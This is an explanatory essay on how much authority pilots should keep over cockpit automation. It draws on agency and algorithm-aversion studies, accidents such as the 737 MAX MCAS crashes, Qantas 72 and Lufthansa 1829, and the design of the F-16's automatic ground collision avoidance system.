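Psychologists call the feeling of control the "sense of agency". They can ask people how much they feel they caused something, but people may report what they think they should feel. Intentional binding is a less direct measure. When people press a key on purpose and something happens shortly afterwards, they judge the gap to be shorter than the same gap after an unintended movement. Researchers assume that a shorter estimate reflects a stronger sense of control.

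Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this to a simplified flying task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, watched an aircraft follow its route on a screen. When another aircraft got in the way, a new heading was needed to avoid it. The software always detected the conflict, but the researchers varied who did the rest:

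| Level of automation | Chose the heading | Set it with a scroll wheel | Engaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Software | Person | Person |
| Third | Software | Software | Person |
| Highest | Software | Software | Software |

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It came 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the heading took effect, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. Each participant did this nine times at each level, and after each set of nine rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

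The more the software did, the longer the delay seemed and the less the participants felt they had caused the manoeuvre. After setting aside other sources of variation, such as differences between participants, the level of automation accounted for 69% of the variation in the time estimates and 79% of the variation in the ratings. Each person's ratings tended to fall as their time estimates rose, with an average correlation of −0.84, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because each correlation used only four points, one per level of automation.

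At the first three levels, participants pressed the same button and waited for the same message. The only difference was how much they had done beforehand, but their sense of control fell each time the software took over another step. If this also holds for pilots, an assistant that works out a complete plan and asks the captain to confirm it would preserve the captain's authority but weaken the captain's sense of having made the decision.

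At the shortest delay, however, the level of automation made no significant difference to the time estimates. This was unexpected, because earlier studies had found weaker binding at longer delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies from task to task, but they had no independent evidence of one here. An aircraft usually begins to respond to the stick in well under 750 milliseconds, so the results may apply more to giving commands to an autopilot than to flying by hand.

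Later reviews mostly summarize this experiment rather than add to it. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* credits it as the first to show that automation weakens both people's perception of the link between an action and its effect and their claim to have caused that effect. Evidence from other tasks supports this. According to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people felt most in control when they had the most alternatives to choose from and least in control when they had only one. They also felt less in control when someone ordered them to act and, according to the review, less responsible as a result. An assistant that offers three diversion airports might therefore leave a captain feeling more responsible than one that offers a single airport, although the captain's legal responsibility is the same either way.

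*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that people struggle to take over when automation fails partly because they have lost the feeling of control. Berberian and colleagues left the question of whether this feeling affects how well people fly to future research.

### Do people accept automation more readily if they can adjust it?

People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether giving people a little control would change this. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use the forecasts of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

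When people could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them. That share was 76% when people could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model. Only 47% of those who could not change it chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could change it by up to 10 percentiles. The share was also 71% when the limit was 5 percentiles, and 68% when it was 2. People wanted some control, but the amount made little difference to their choice.

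The adjustments often made the forecasts worse. In the first round of a third experiment, participants who had to follow the model made smaller errors than those who could change its forecasts freely, but were less satisfied. People who had been able to adjust the model were later more willing to use it without any adjustment (30% against 12%). Control helped because it led people to use a model that was better than their own judgement, and limiting the adjustments kept them from making the forecasts much worse.

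Logg, Minson and Moore argue in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues had earlier found that most people chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but turned against it after seeing it err. Airline pilots have had years to see automation err, so they may be more like the people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

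These forecasts differ greatly from decisions on a flight deck, though. The participants were students and online workers who stood to lose a few dollars at most. Each forecast was separate, whereas a pilot's wrong turn changes the situation for the next decision. Pilots also often have information that the software lacks, such as what the clouds ahead look like, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve accuracy in such cases. They call for research with professional forecasters.

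Pilots are also asking for much more than the ability to make small adjustments. The right to overrule an AI system completely is closest to the experimental condition in which people could change the model's forecasts freely. That freedom made people more satisfied, but their forecasts had larger errors than the model's own. The experiments make it plausible that some control would help pilots accept a cockpit assistant, but they don't show that full control would help pilots use it well.

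### A hand over the disengage switch

A little evidence comes from real flights. The Canadian company Ribbit fitted a small two-seat aeroplane with a system that can taxi, take off, fly a route and land by itself. A safety pilot on board could disengage it and fly by hand. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of test data from 2021 to 2023 to find out how the crew's trust changed during a flight.

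Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from tests they had taken part in. They estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, from 0 to 1, and how much trust the situation had required. In this model, a person steps in when the required trust rises above the actual trust.

During take-off and landing, when the stakes were high, the test pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch. If the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, the pilot became more stressed and trusted the system less, even when the movement was safe. In cruise, the pilot moved the hand away. The system held its path more precisely than the pilot did and gave a smoother ride, and the pilot slowly came to trust it more. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because the system accelerated and braked too gently for their liking.

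In one set of tests, the aircraft had to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. The pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the system flew it, even though they knew the system could control the movements more finely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sense of control and the physical stress of the motion may explain this.

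These findings are weak evidence about trust. The participants reconstructed their feelings afterwards, partly from their own body language, so they inferred low trust partly from having kept a hand over the switch. That may simply have been good practice in a prototype close to the ground. Five of the paper's seven authors work for Ribbit. Since the pilot on board always had the switch, the tests cannot show how pilots would have behaved without it. They do show that pilots let an experimental system take off and land while keeping a way to stop it within reach.

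### When control is only a feeling

If a small amount of control is enough to win people over, a manufacturer could give pilots only that much, and might even win them over with less. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), participants tried to stop a moving circle near a goal by pressing a key. In 86% of the trials, the circle stopped automatically whatever they did, and the participants knew that such trials existed. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key. The flash had nothing to do with stopping the circle, but participants felt more control over the stop when they saw it.

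Pilots' sense of control over today's autopilots is better founded, because they can actually take back control of the aircraft. For *In control or out of control?*, Bardmann, Ruiner and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people who work at German airports or on aircraft, including six pilots, and found that they felt autonomous as long as they could intervene. One pilot said he could switch off the autopilot at the push of a button. Another said she flies the take-off, hands over to the autopilot, and takes the controls back 300 feet above the ground, mostly watching in between.

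Even a real control can give a pilot a false sense of being in control. On flight 447, one pilot pushed his stick forward while the other pulled back. Neither could feel the other's input through his own stick, so each could think he was flying the aircraft without knowing that the other was working against him.

With an AI assistant, the gap may be harder to spot. The assistant might select a diversion airport, prepare the route and ask the captain to confirm. If the captain has the time and information to judge the choice, the confirm button gives real control. If not, the captain will press it almost every time, and the button does little more than the flash on the circle. Pressing it also leaves a record that the captain agreed, which would make it easier to blame the captain if the airport turned out to be a bad choice.

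## What has happened when automation acted against the pilots?

The systems described here were all conventional flight-control software, which followed rules that engineers had written and used no machine learning. In four of the five cases, the software applied its rules to false sensor readings and pushed the nose down while the pilots were trying to hold it up. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the fifth, in which an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in October 2025.

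Two of these events ended within seconds. In the other three, the outcome depended largely on whether the crew could work out what to switch off, and on how the aircraft flew once they had switched it off.

### What MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the engine housings produce extra lift, which makes it easier to pull the nose up further. Certification rules require that pulling the nose up get harder as the aircraft approaches a stall, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down at high angles of attack when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that the purpose of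 MCAS was to meet the certification rules, although news reports often called it an anti-stall system.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally control pitch with the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the back of the stabiliser. They can also trim the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser itself with a thumb switch, so that the aircraft holds its pitch without constant pushing or pulling on the column. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevator, so if it tilts far enough, it can overpower the elevator even when the pilot pulls the column all the way back.

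The original version of MCAS worked in a cycle:

1. The software read the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading was too high, it tilted the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
2. The pilot could interrupt the movement with the thumb switch and trim the nose up again.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could act again. If the sensor still gave a high reading, the stabiliser tilted by up to another 2.5 degrees.

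Steps 2 and 3 could repeat without limit. Pilots could override MCAS with the thumb switch, but the effect lasted only five seconds. If a pilot trimmed back less than MCAS had added, the nose-down trim increased with each cycle.

Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On a 737, this normally interrupts nose-down trim, but Boeing exempted MCAS because it was designed to act while the pilot was pulling. The remaining way to stop it was to use the two cutout switches between the pilots' seats, which disconnected the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

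Boeing did not describe MCAS in the manuals it gave to crews. In its safety assessment, Boeing treated a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure in which the trim moves by itself, and assumed that pilots would recognise it and react within seconds. US investigators reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed angle-of-attack sensor sets off.

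### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators traced the loss of control to a recently installed angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), this sensor was the only source of data for the "undisclosed" MCAS.

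The aircraft had flown with the same fault the evening before. That crew did not know about MCAS either, but a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and helped them. They treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain's entry in the maintenance log left out important details, including that the crew had used the cutout switches, and the mechanics did not find the faulty sensor.

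On the next flight, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS started once the crew had retracted the flaps. The crew never used the cutout switches, but the captain trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control while the first officer looked for a checklist. Then the captain handed over the controls. The first officer trimmed for shorter periods, so each activation left the nose further down, until he could no longer hold it up.

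The investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. The Jakarta Post (2019) reports that the factors included design errors and a lack of information on what to do if the system failed.

The crew flying the evening before stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed. But they had an extra person to watch and think, and it is uncertain whether two pilots alone would have worked out how to stop it. An accurate description of MCAS would have helped both crews connect the shaking column, the conflicting instruments and the moving trim.

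### Ethiopian 302

In November 2018, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how crews should respond to uncommanded movement of the stabiliser, including by using the cutout switches. Aviation Week reports that regulators ordered airlines to pass on the instructions but did not require formal training.

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor failed almost immediately. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. The Ethiopian investigators did not accept this explanation.

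According to the flight data, MCAS first moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 on the 737's trim scale, where a lower number means more nose-down. The captain trimmed it back only slightly, and the second activation took it to 0.4. The crew then trimmed it up to 2.3 and used the cutout switches. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabiliser did not move.

The crew had disengaged MCAS, but the aircraft was still far out of trim. According to the article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, either cutout switch on earlier 737s left some electric trim control, whereas on the MAX both switches removed all of it, including the pilots' thumb switches. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes that this left only the hand-operated trim wheel. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working. The engines were still near take-off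 power and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed, so the air pressed hard on the stabiliser. The pilots increased the load by pulling on the elevator. They could have reduced it by briefly letting the nose drop, but they were close to the ground.

The data then show two short nose-up inputs from the thumb switches, so the crew must have turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after take-off.

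Investigators still disagree about the crew's part. The Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing in their report and described the dive as "unrecoverable", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). According to AINonline (2022), the NTSB argued that the crew could have kept the aircraft controllable by trimming the nose up with the thumb switches, and that the control forces would then have stayed manageable even after they used the cutout switches. The NTSB also wanted the report to add that the airline had failed to prepare its crews. France's BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but criticised the analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS activated.

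These positions are closer than they sound. A crew that trimmed fully, reduced thrust and then used the cutout switches would probably have survived. This crew had to take those steps in that order near the ground, with a stall warning shaking the column, and had read about the failure but never practised it. The NTSB's criticism of the airline also concerns preparation, which individual pilots do not control. Pilots had instructions for switching MCAS off, but the state of the aircraft when they did so mattered just as much.

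### How Boeing changed MCAS

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. Boeing had described three changes to MCAS in its response to the Indonesian report:

- The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only if they agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading, so it cannot add one movement to another.
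- It can never tilt the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the control column.

Comparing the two sensors would have kept MCAS from activating on either accident flight, since only one sensor was wrong each time. If both sensors failed in the same way and agreed on a false value, the other two changes would still protect the crew, because MCAS would act only once and the pilot could hold the nose up by pulling back on the control column.

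The third change lets pilots override MCAS with the control column, which they reach for instinctively. They no longer have to diagnose the fault before they can keep the aircraft level. Boeing also updated its manuals and training, and regulators required pilots to practise in a simulator before flying the MAX again.

### Qantas 72

The hard limits on Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft also depend on sensor data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three units on board measured speed, altitude and angle of attack, among other things. One started sending brief false values, or spikes, without marking them as invalid.

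The flight-control computers were designed to filter out spikes in angle-of-attack data. When one unit's reading jumped, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could use the false reading. They then reacted as if the aircraft was about to stall, although the other two units were working correctly.

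The autopilot had already disconnected and the captain was flying by hand when the nose dropped. He immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but told investigators that this seemed to have no effect at first. The computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. The aircraft then responded to the captain, after losing 650 feet. It pitched down again nearly three minutes later, less violently, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

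*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, states that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The crew could see fault messages but could not know that a filter in the flight-control software had let bad data through.

Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the bureau's finding that the QF72 pitch-down was the only one known to have resulted from this design limitation in more than 28 million flight hours. Pilots therefore had good reason to trust the protection and no warning of how it could fail. The manufacturer's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered what frequent spikes could do. Airbus redesigned the filter, but investigators never found out why the unit had produced the spikes.

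### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in position as it climbed out of Bilbao for Munich. The readings were harmless at first, but the permitted angle gets smaller as an aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound. Near 31,000 feet, the limit fell below the frozen readings, and the automatic stall protection pushed the nose down.

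The aircraft lost 4,000 feet. BFU (2015), the German accident investigation bureau, found that normal sidestick inputs could not stop the protection. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that the computer rejected data from the third sensor, which was working, because they differed from the data from the two frozen sensors. This majority vote was meant to protect the aircraft from a bad sensor, but it excluded the good one. After the descent, the captain could fly level only by holding the stick about two-thirds of the way back.

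The crew contacted the airline's maintenance department at 08:11. They first switched off the third air-data unit, which processed the readings from the working sensor, but nothing changed. Just before 09:00, a technician who had looked at the data suggested that the first two sensors might have frozen and that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew did so at 08:59. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they had only one source left and changed to Alternate Law, a mode with fewer protections. The captain could let go of the stick, and the autopilot worked again. The crew continued to Munich and landed safely.

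The crew had no switch labelled for the function that was pushing the nose down. They disabled it indirectly, by cutting off its data, and needed 48 minutes and the help of an engineer on the ground to work out how. They had time because they were high up and the captain could hold the aircraft level. EASA issued an emergency directive in December 2014 and later superseded it with *AD 2015-0087* (2015), an order on replacing the sensors.

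### The A320 recall of November 2025

JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air on 30 October 2025 when its nose suddenly dropped. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and the autopilot then corrected it, according to the French bureau BEA's summary, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' record as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

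In this case, one automated system corrected what another had done. The suspected source of the problem is one of the two elevator aileron computers, which turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. According to the French summary, the event probably happened as control switched from one of these computers to the other.

On 28 November, Airbus asked airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computers. The same day, EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to do the work before affected aircraft carried passengers again. For most aircraft, this meant reinstalling the previous software version, which took a few hours at most. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the number of affected aircraft on the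 US register at about 550 and states that an uncommanded elevator movement could, at worst, exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft soon still needed the fix.

The cause is still undetermined. A copy of the US record, posted in January as Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), describes the investigation as ongoing and the design of the computer's software as a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, is equally cautious. In a separate notice, EASA says a software update introduced the weakness. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, passengers suing the two companies dispute the solar radiation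 explanation, and their lawyers instead blame the switch between computers. Both explanations could be true if corrupted data triggered the switch, but no investigator has established this.

### Which of the pilots' demands do these cases support?

| Flight | False input | What the machine did | Could the pilots counter it? | Did they know how to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | One sensor reading too high | Trimmed nose-down again and again | Yes, for a few seconds at a time | No |
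| Ethiopian 302 | One broken sensor | Trimmed nose-down four times, once without effect | At first, but not by hand at high speed | Partly, from written instructions |
| Qantas 72 | Spikes from one of three units | Pitched down twice | Not immediately | No |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Two frozen sensors out of three | Held the nose down | Only with constant back-stick, after losing height | Not until maintenance helped |
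| JetBlue 1230 | Not established | Pitched down for 4–5 seconds | The autopilot corrected it first | Not established |

Investigators study flights where something went wrong, so these cases can't show how often automation overrules pilots correctly. Envelope protection also prevents accidents, and that benefit has to count in any decision on whether to keep it.

Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829 are the clearest support for the demand that a machine must not act against the pilot's decisions. On both flights, the pilot at the controls pulled back but could not stop the descent at first, because the software gave its own limit priority over the stick. An override through the stick itself would have helped the Lufthansa crew most, since they already knew which way they wanted the nose to go, just not why it wouldn't. On Qantas 72, it would probably have reduced the fall, but people were hitting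 the ceiling within two seconds, before even an alert pilot could do much. The redesigned MCAS gives pilots this kind of override.

Pilots have had mixed results from switching systems off. Doing so saved the Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash, and switching off an air-data unit solved the problem on Lufthansa 1829. On Ethiopian 302, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim that the crew needed to reverse the nose-down trim MCAS had applied.

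Knowledge mattered more in these cases than the pilots' demands suggest. On Lion Air 610, and for most of an hour on Lufthansa 1829, the crew had a way to stop the automation but nobody on board knew it was the right one. Most pilots surveyed by Miller and colleagues wanted both training on the specific AI system and an override, and these cases suggest that the override may be of little use without the training. They also suggest that a machine-learning system could be harder to deal with. The Lufthansa technician found the answer because the protection followed a fixed rule that he could reason about from the sensor data, and a trained model may not have such a rule.

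The A320 recall offers some support for gradual introduction. A software update had reached thousands of aircraft before anyone recognised its weakness, and a slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them. But a slower rollout would probably not have caught the fault on Qantas 72, which appeared once in 28 million flight hours. Gradual introduction also helps only if people act on what they learn. After Lion Air 610, the 737 MAX fleet kept flying with the original MCAS for more than four months.

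## Should a machine ever be able to overrule the pilot?

Automation has also overruled pilots rightly. Since 2014, software has pulled a dozen F-16 fighters out of dives that their pilots were not going to stop. Machine override makes most sense when the pilot is unconscious or disoriented, the danger is easy to calculate and only seconds remain. The case for it weakens as flying gets safer, because when real emergencies are rarer, a larger share of the machine's interventions will be mistakes. Denying the pilot a way to cancel an intervention is even harder to justify, because it is necessary only when the pilot means to crash, and a system that could stop such a pilot would bring its own dangers.

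### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing both build envelope protection into their fly-by-wire airliners, but they disagree about whether a pilot should be able to override its limits.

Airbus uses hard limits. Besides limiting bank, the computers of a fully working A320 with its flaps up keep the load between −1 and +2.5 g, where 1 g is the aircraft's ordinary weight. They also keep the wing just short of a stall, however far back the pilot pulls the stick. Airbus reasons that a frightened pilot should be able to pull all the way back at once and get the aircraft's maximum safe performance. Airline pilots almost never fly near these limits, so few have much practice at finding them by feel.

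Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. The control column gets heavier as the aircraft slows towards a stall, and the control wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees of bank. This resistance warns the pilot that a limit is near, but a pilot who keeps pulling or turning can exceed it. Boeing reasons that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should make the final decision.

Suppose a crew descending in cloud gets a "pull up" warning because a ridge lies ahead. In both the A320 and the 777, the pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose. The A320 pilot pulls the stick fully back and holds it there, and the computers keep the wing close to its maximum lift. The 777 pilot has to stop pulling when the column begins to shake, then hold the aircraft at that point by hand. A skilled pilot does this almost as well as the computers, but a startled one may pull too little and hit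 the ridge, or pull too hard and stall.

The soft limit is better if only a 3 g pull would clear the ridge. The 777 pilot can try it and risk bending the aircraft, while the A320 pilot gets no more than 2.5 g. This difference matters only above about 1.7 times the stalling speed, because a wing cannot produce 3 g below that. The soft limit is also better when the sensors are wrong, as on Qantas 72, because the pilot can override a limit triggered by false data.

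Each side can cite an accident. In 1985, the crew of China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with conventional controls, lost control over the Pacific and fell some 30,000 feet. They pulled about 5 g in the recovery, twice what the aircraft was designed for, and landed with a damaged tail, and everyone survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, though a limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive. In 2009, an A320 lost both engines over New York and came down on the Hudson River. Its software protections let the captain pull the stick fully back without stalling, but US investigators found that the software had also weakened his last nose-up inputs before the aircraft touched the water.

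### Do protected aircraft crash less often?

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations. Generation 3, from 1980, has electronic displays and flight management computers. Generation 4, from 1988, adds fly-by-wire and envelope protection. Fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight were 91% rarer per flight in generation 4 than in generation 3. Over the last decade, generation 4 had none, while generation 3 had about 0.06 per million flights.

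The zero is unlikely to be luck. Generation 4 aircraft made around 21 million flights in 2025, and at generation 3's rate they would have had about one such accident that year. But the zero depends partly on the choice of decade. Air France 447 and the AirAsia A320 that stalled and crashed into the Java Sea in December 2014 were both generation 4 aircraft, and both accidents happened before the period began. On both flights the stall protection had stopped working before the crew lost control, so these accidents are weak evidence against the protection when it is working.

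The comparison cannot show whether hard limits are better than soft ones, because generation 4 includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits. Airbus aircraft made 79% of that generation's flights in 2025, but Airbus does not publish separate loss-of-control rates for the two designs.

The comparison also reflects differences other than envelope protection. Newer aircraft have more reliable engines, so their crews face fewer failures that can lead to a loss of control. Older aircraft tend to pass to poorer airlines, which may train their crews less and fly to airports with worse weather and fewer landing aids. Airbus itself gives part of the credit to training, regulation and safety culture. Looking only at the last decade removes some of the difference in era, but old and new aircraft still fly for different airlines on different routes.

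Runway accidents give a rough idea of how much these other factors matter. Fatal accidents in which an aircraft ran off the runway were 60% rarer in generation 4, and limits on bank and angle of attack do little to prevent those. If newer aircraft are around 60% safer for general reasons, envelope protection could still account for a good deal of the 91% fall. Comparing A320s with Boeing 737s of the same age on similar routes would provide better evidence.

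The categories also favour automation. An accident counts as loss of control only if a system failure was not the main cause, and system failures include design faults. A crash caused by flight-control software could therefore be left out of the loss-of-control rate. The 737 MAX is also classed as generation 3, so its crashes would not count against the protected aircraft however they were categorised. The figures are good evidence that protected aircraft lose control less often, but weaker evidence about how many lives the protections save once their own failures are counted.

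### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops pilots from flying a working aircraft into a mountain, which envelope protection does not do. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns or, at night, lose track of which way is up, and then a warning is no use to them.

The system repeats one calculation throughout the flight. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of NASA slides on its development, breaks it into steps:

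1. The computer takes the aircraft's position and motion and picks out the part of a stored terrain map that the aircraft could reach.
2. It divides that area into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band. This turns the landscape into a simple side-on profile.
3. It simulates a rescue that starts now. The simulated aircraft waits out a short system delay, rolls its wings level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs away.
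4. It compares the simulated path with the terrain profile. If the path clears the ground with time to spare, the computer does nothing and starts again.
5. When the spare time runs out, the autopilot flies the rescue for real and then hands the aircraft back.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at a hillside and the computer's simulation shows that a pull-up started three seconds from now would still avoid a crash. The computer does not act yet. If the pilot pulls up a second later, the system never intervenes, and the pilot may not notice that it was calculating the time left.

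The system waits this long because pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of flying in the test aircraft in 1998, reports that pilots diving at the ground typically began to pull up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit it. A system that acted earlier would often interrupt a pilot who was in control. Waiting also provides good evidence that the pilot isn't going to pull up, because a conscious pilot would already have done so.

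Skoog ranks three design rules. The first is to do no harm, so the system should manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain that this won't make things worse. The second is not to interfere with the mission. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's only purpose, because a false pull-up can kill a pilot who was in no danger, and pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. Under this ranking, the system should not intervene when its data are in doubt. The original MCAS followed no such rule and acted on data from a single sensor.

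### What the pilot can still do

The developers first gave pilots full power to override the rescue, because pilots were adamant about having final authority. *Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that in tests, pushing the stick the wrong way for just 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of feet of altitude. Disorientation often causes these dives, and a disoriented pilot is quite likely to push the wrong way.

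In the version flown in 1998, the team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the rescue. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit, and could cancel the rescue with a paddle switch on the stick or by pushing with 19 pounds of force. Small, possibly accidental movements could not override the machine. This arrangement largely meets both sides' concerns, because it removes the control that a confused pilot is likely to misuse but still lets the pilot deliberately disengage the machine if it is wrong.

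About five seconds before a rescue, two arrowheads appeared on the pilot's display and moved towards each other, meeting as the system took over. This gave a pilot who was awake time to act first.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. One of the pilots was a foreign student on a training flight over Arizona, Air Force Reserve Command reports. The manufacturer and the air force both have an interest in a high number, but each rescue is a specific flight in which the aircraft was heading for the ground and the pilot had not reacted. Neither count comes with a figure for false pull-ups, or with the flight hours needed to calculate a rate.

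### Why test pilots came to trust it

F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS on or off, so it can save only those who leave it on. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) studied what persuaded 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California to leave it on. The researchers surveyed the pilots online, then interviewed them for between 20 minutes and an hour and looked for common themes in the interviews.

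The absence of false alarms mattered most. Engineers had set the system's timing by having pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at the limit of their comfort and rate their anxiety. This showed how late a rescue had to start for pilots not to resent it. The machine has to act between that moment and the last one at which a rescue still works, a window called the "nuisance budget".

The pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work in tests, the arrowheads showed them when it was about to act, and it flew the same wings-level pull-up they had learned in training. Lyons and colleagues conclude that pilots became much more accepting once they stopped worrying that it would interfere. So pilots who value the final say will accept being overruled, at least if it happens rarely, predictably and only when they would otherwise die.

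The fifteen test pilots were a small and unusual group. Unlike ordinary squadron pilots, they had watched the system being perfected, and interviews cannot measure how much each factor contributed. The researchers also worried that pilots might trust the system too much. A pilot who believes the machine will always step in may fly closer to the ground than before, and could even use the arrowheads to judge how close is possible.

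### Would it work in civil aircraft?

A test pilot who had worked on the F-16 system expected it to reach airliners soon, but Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no near-term plans to do this. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not have such a system.

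The physics is less favourable for an airliner, though. In any pull-up near level flight, 1 g holds the aircraft up and only the rest bends its path. A 5 g pull leaves 4 g for the turn and a 2 g pull leaves 1 g, so at the same speed the gentler pull-up follows a curve four times as wide. An airliner would have to start its rescue much earlier, when a competent crew might still be flying a normal approach into a mountain airport, so its nuisance budget could be close to nothing.

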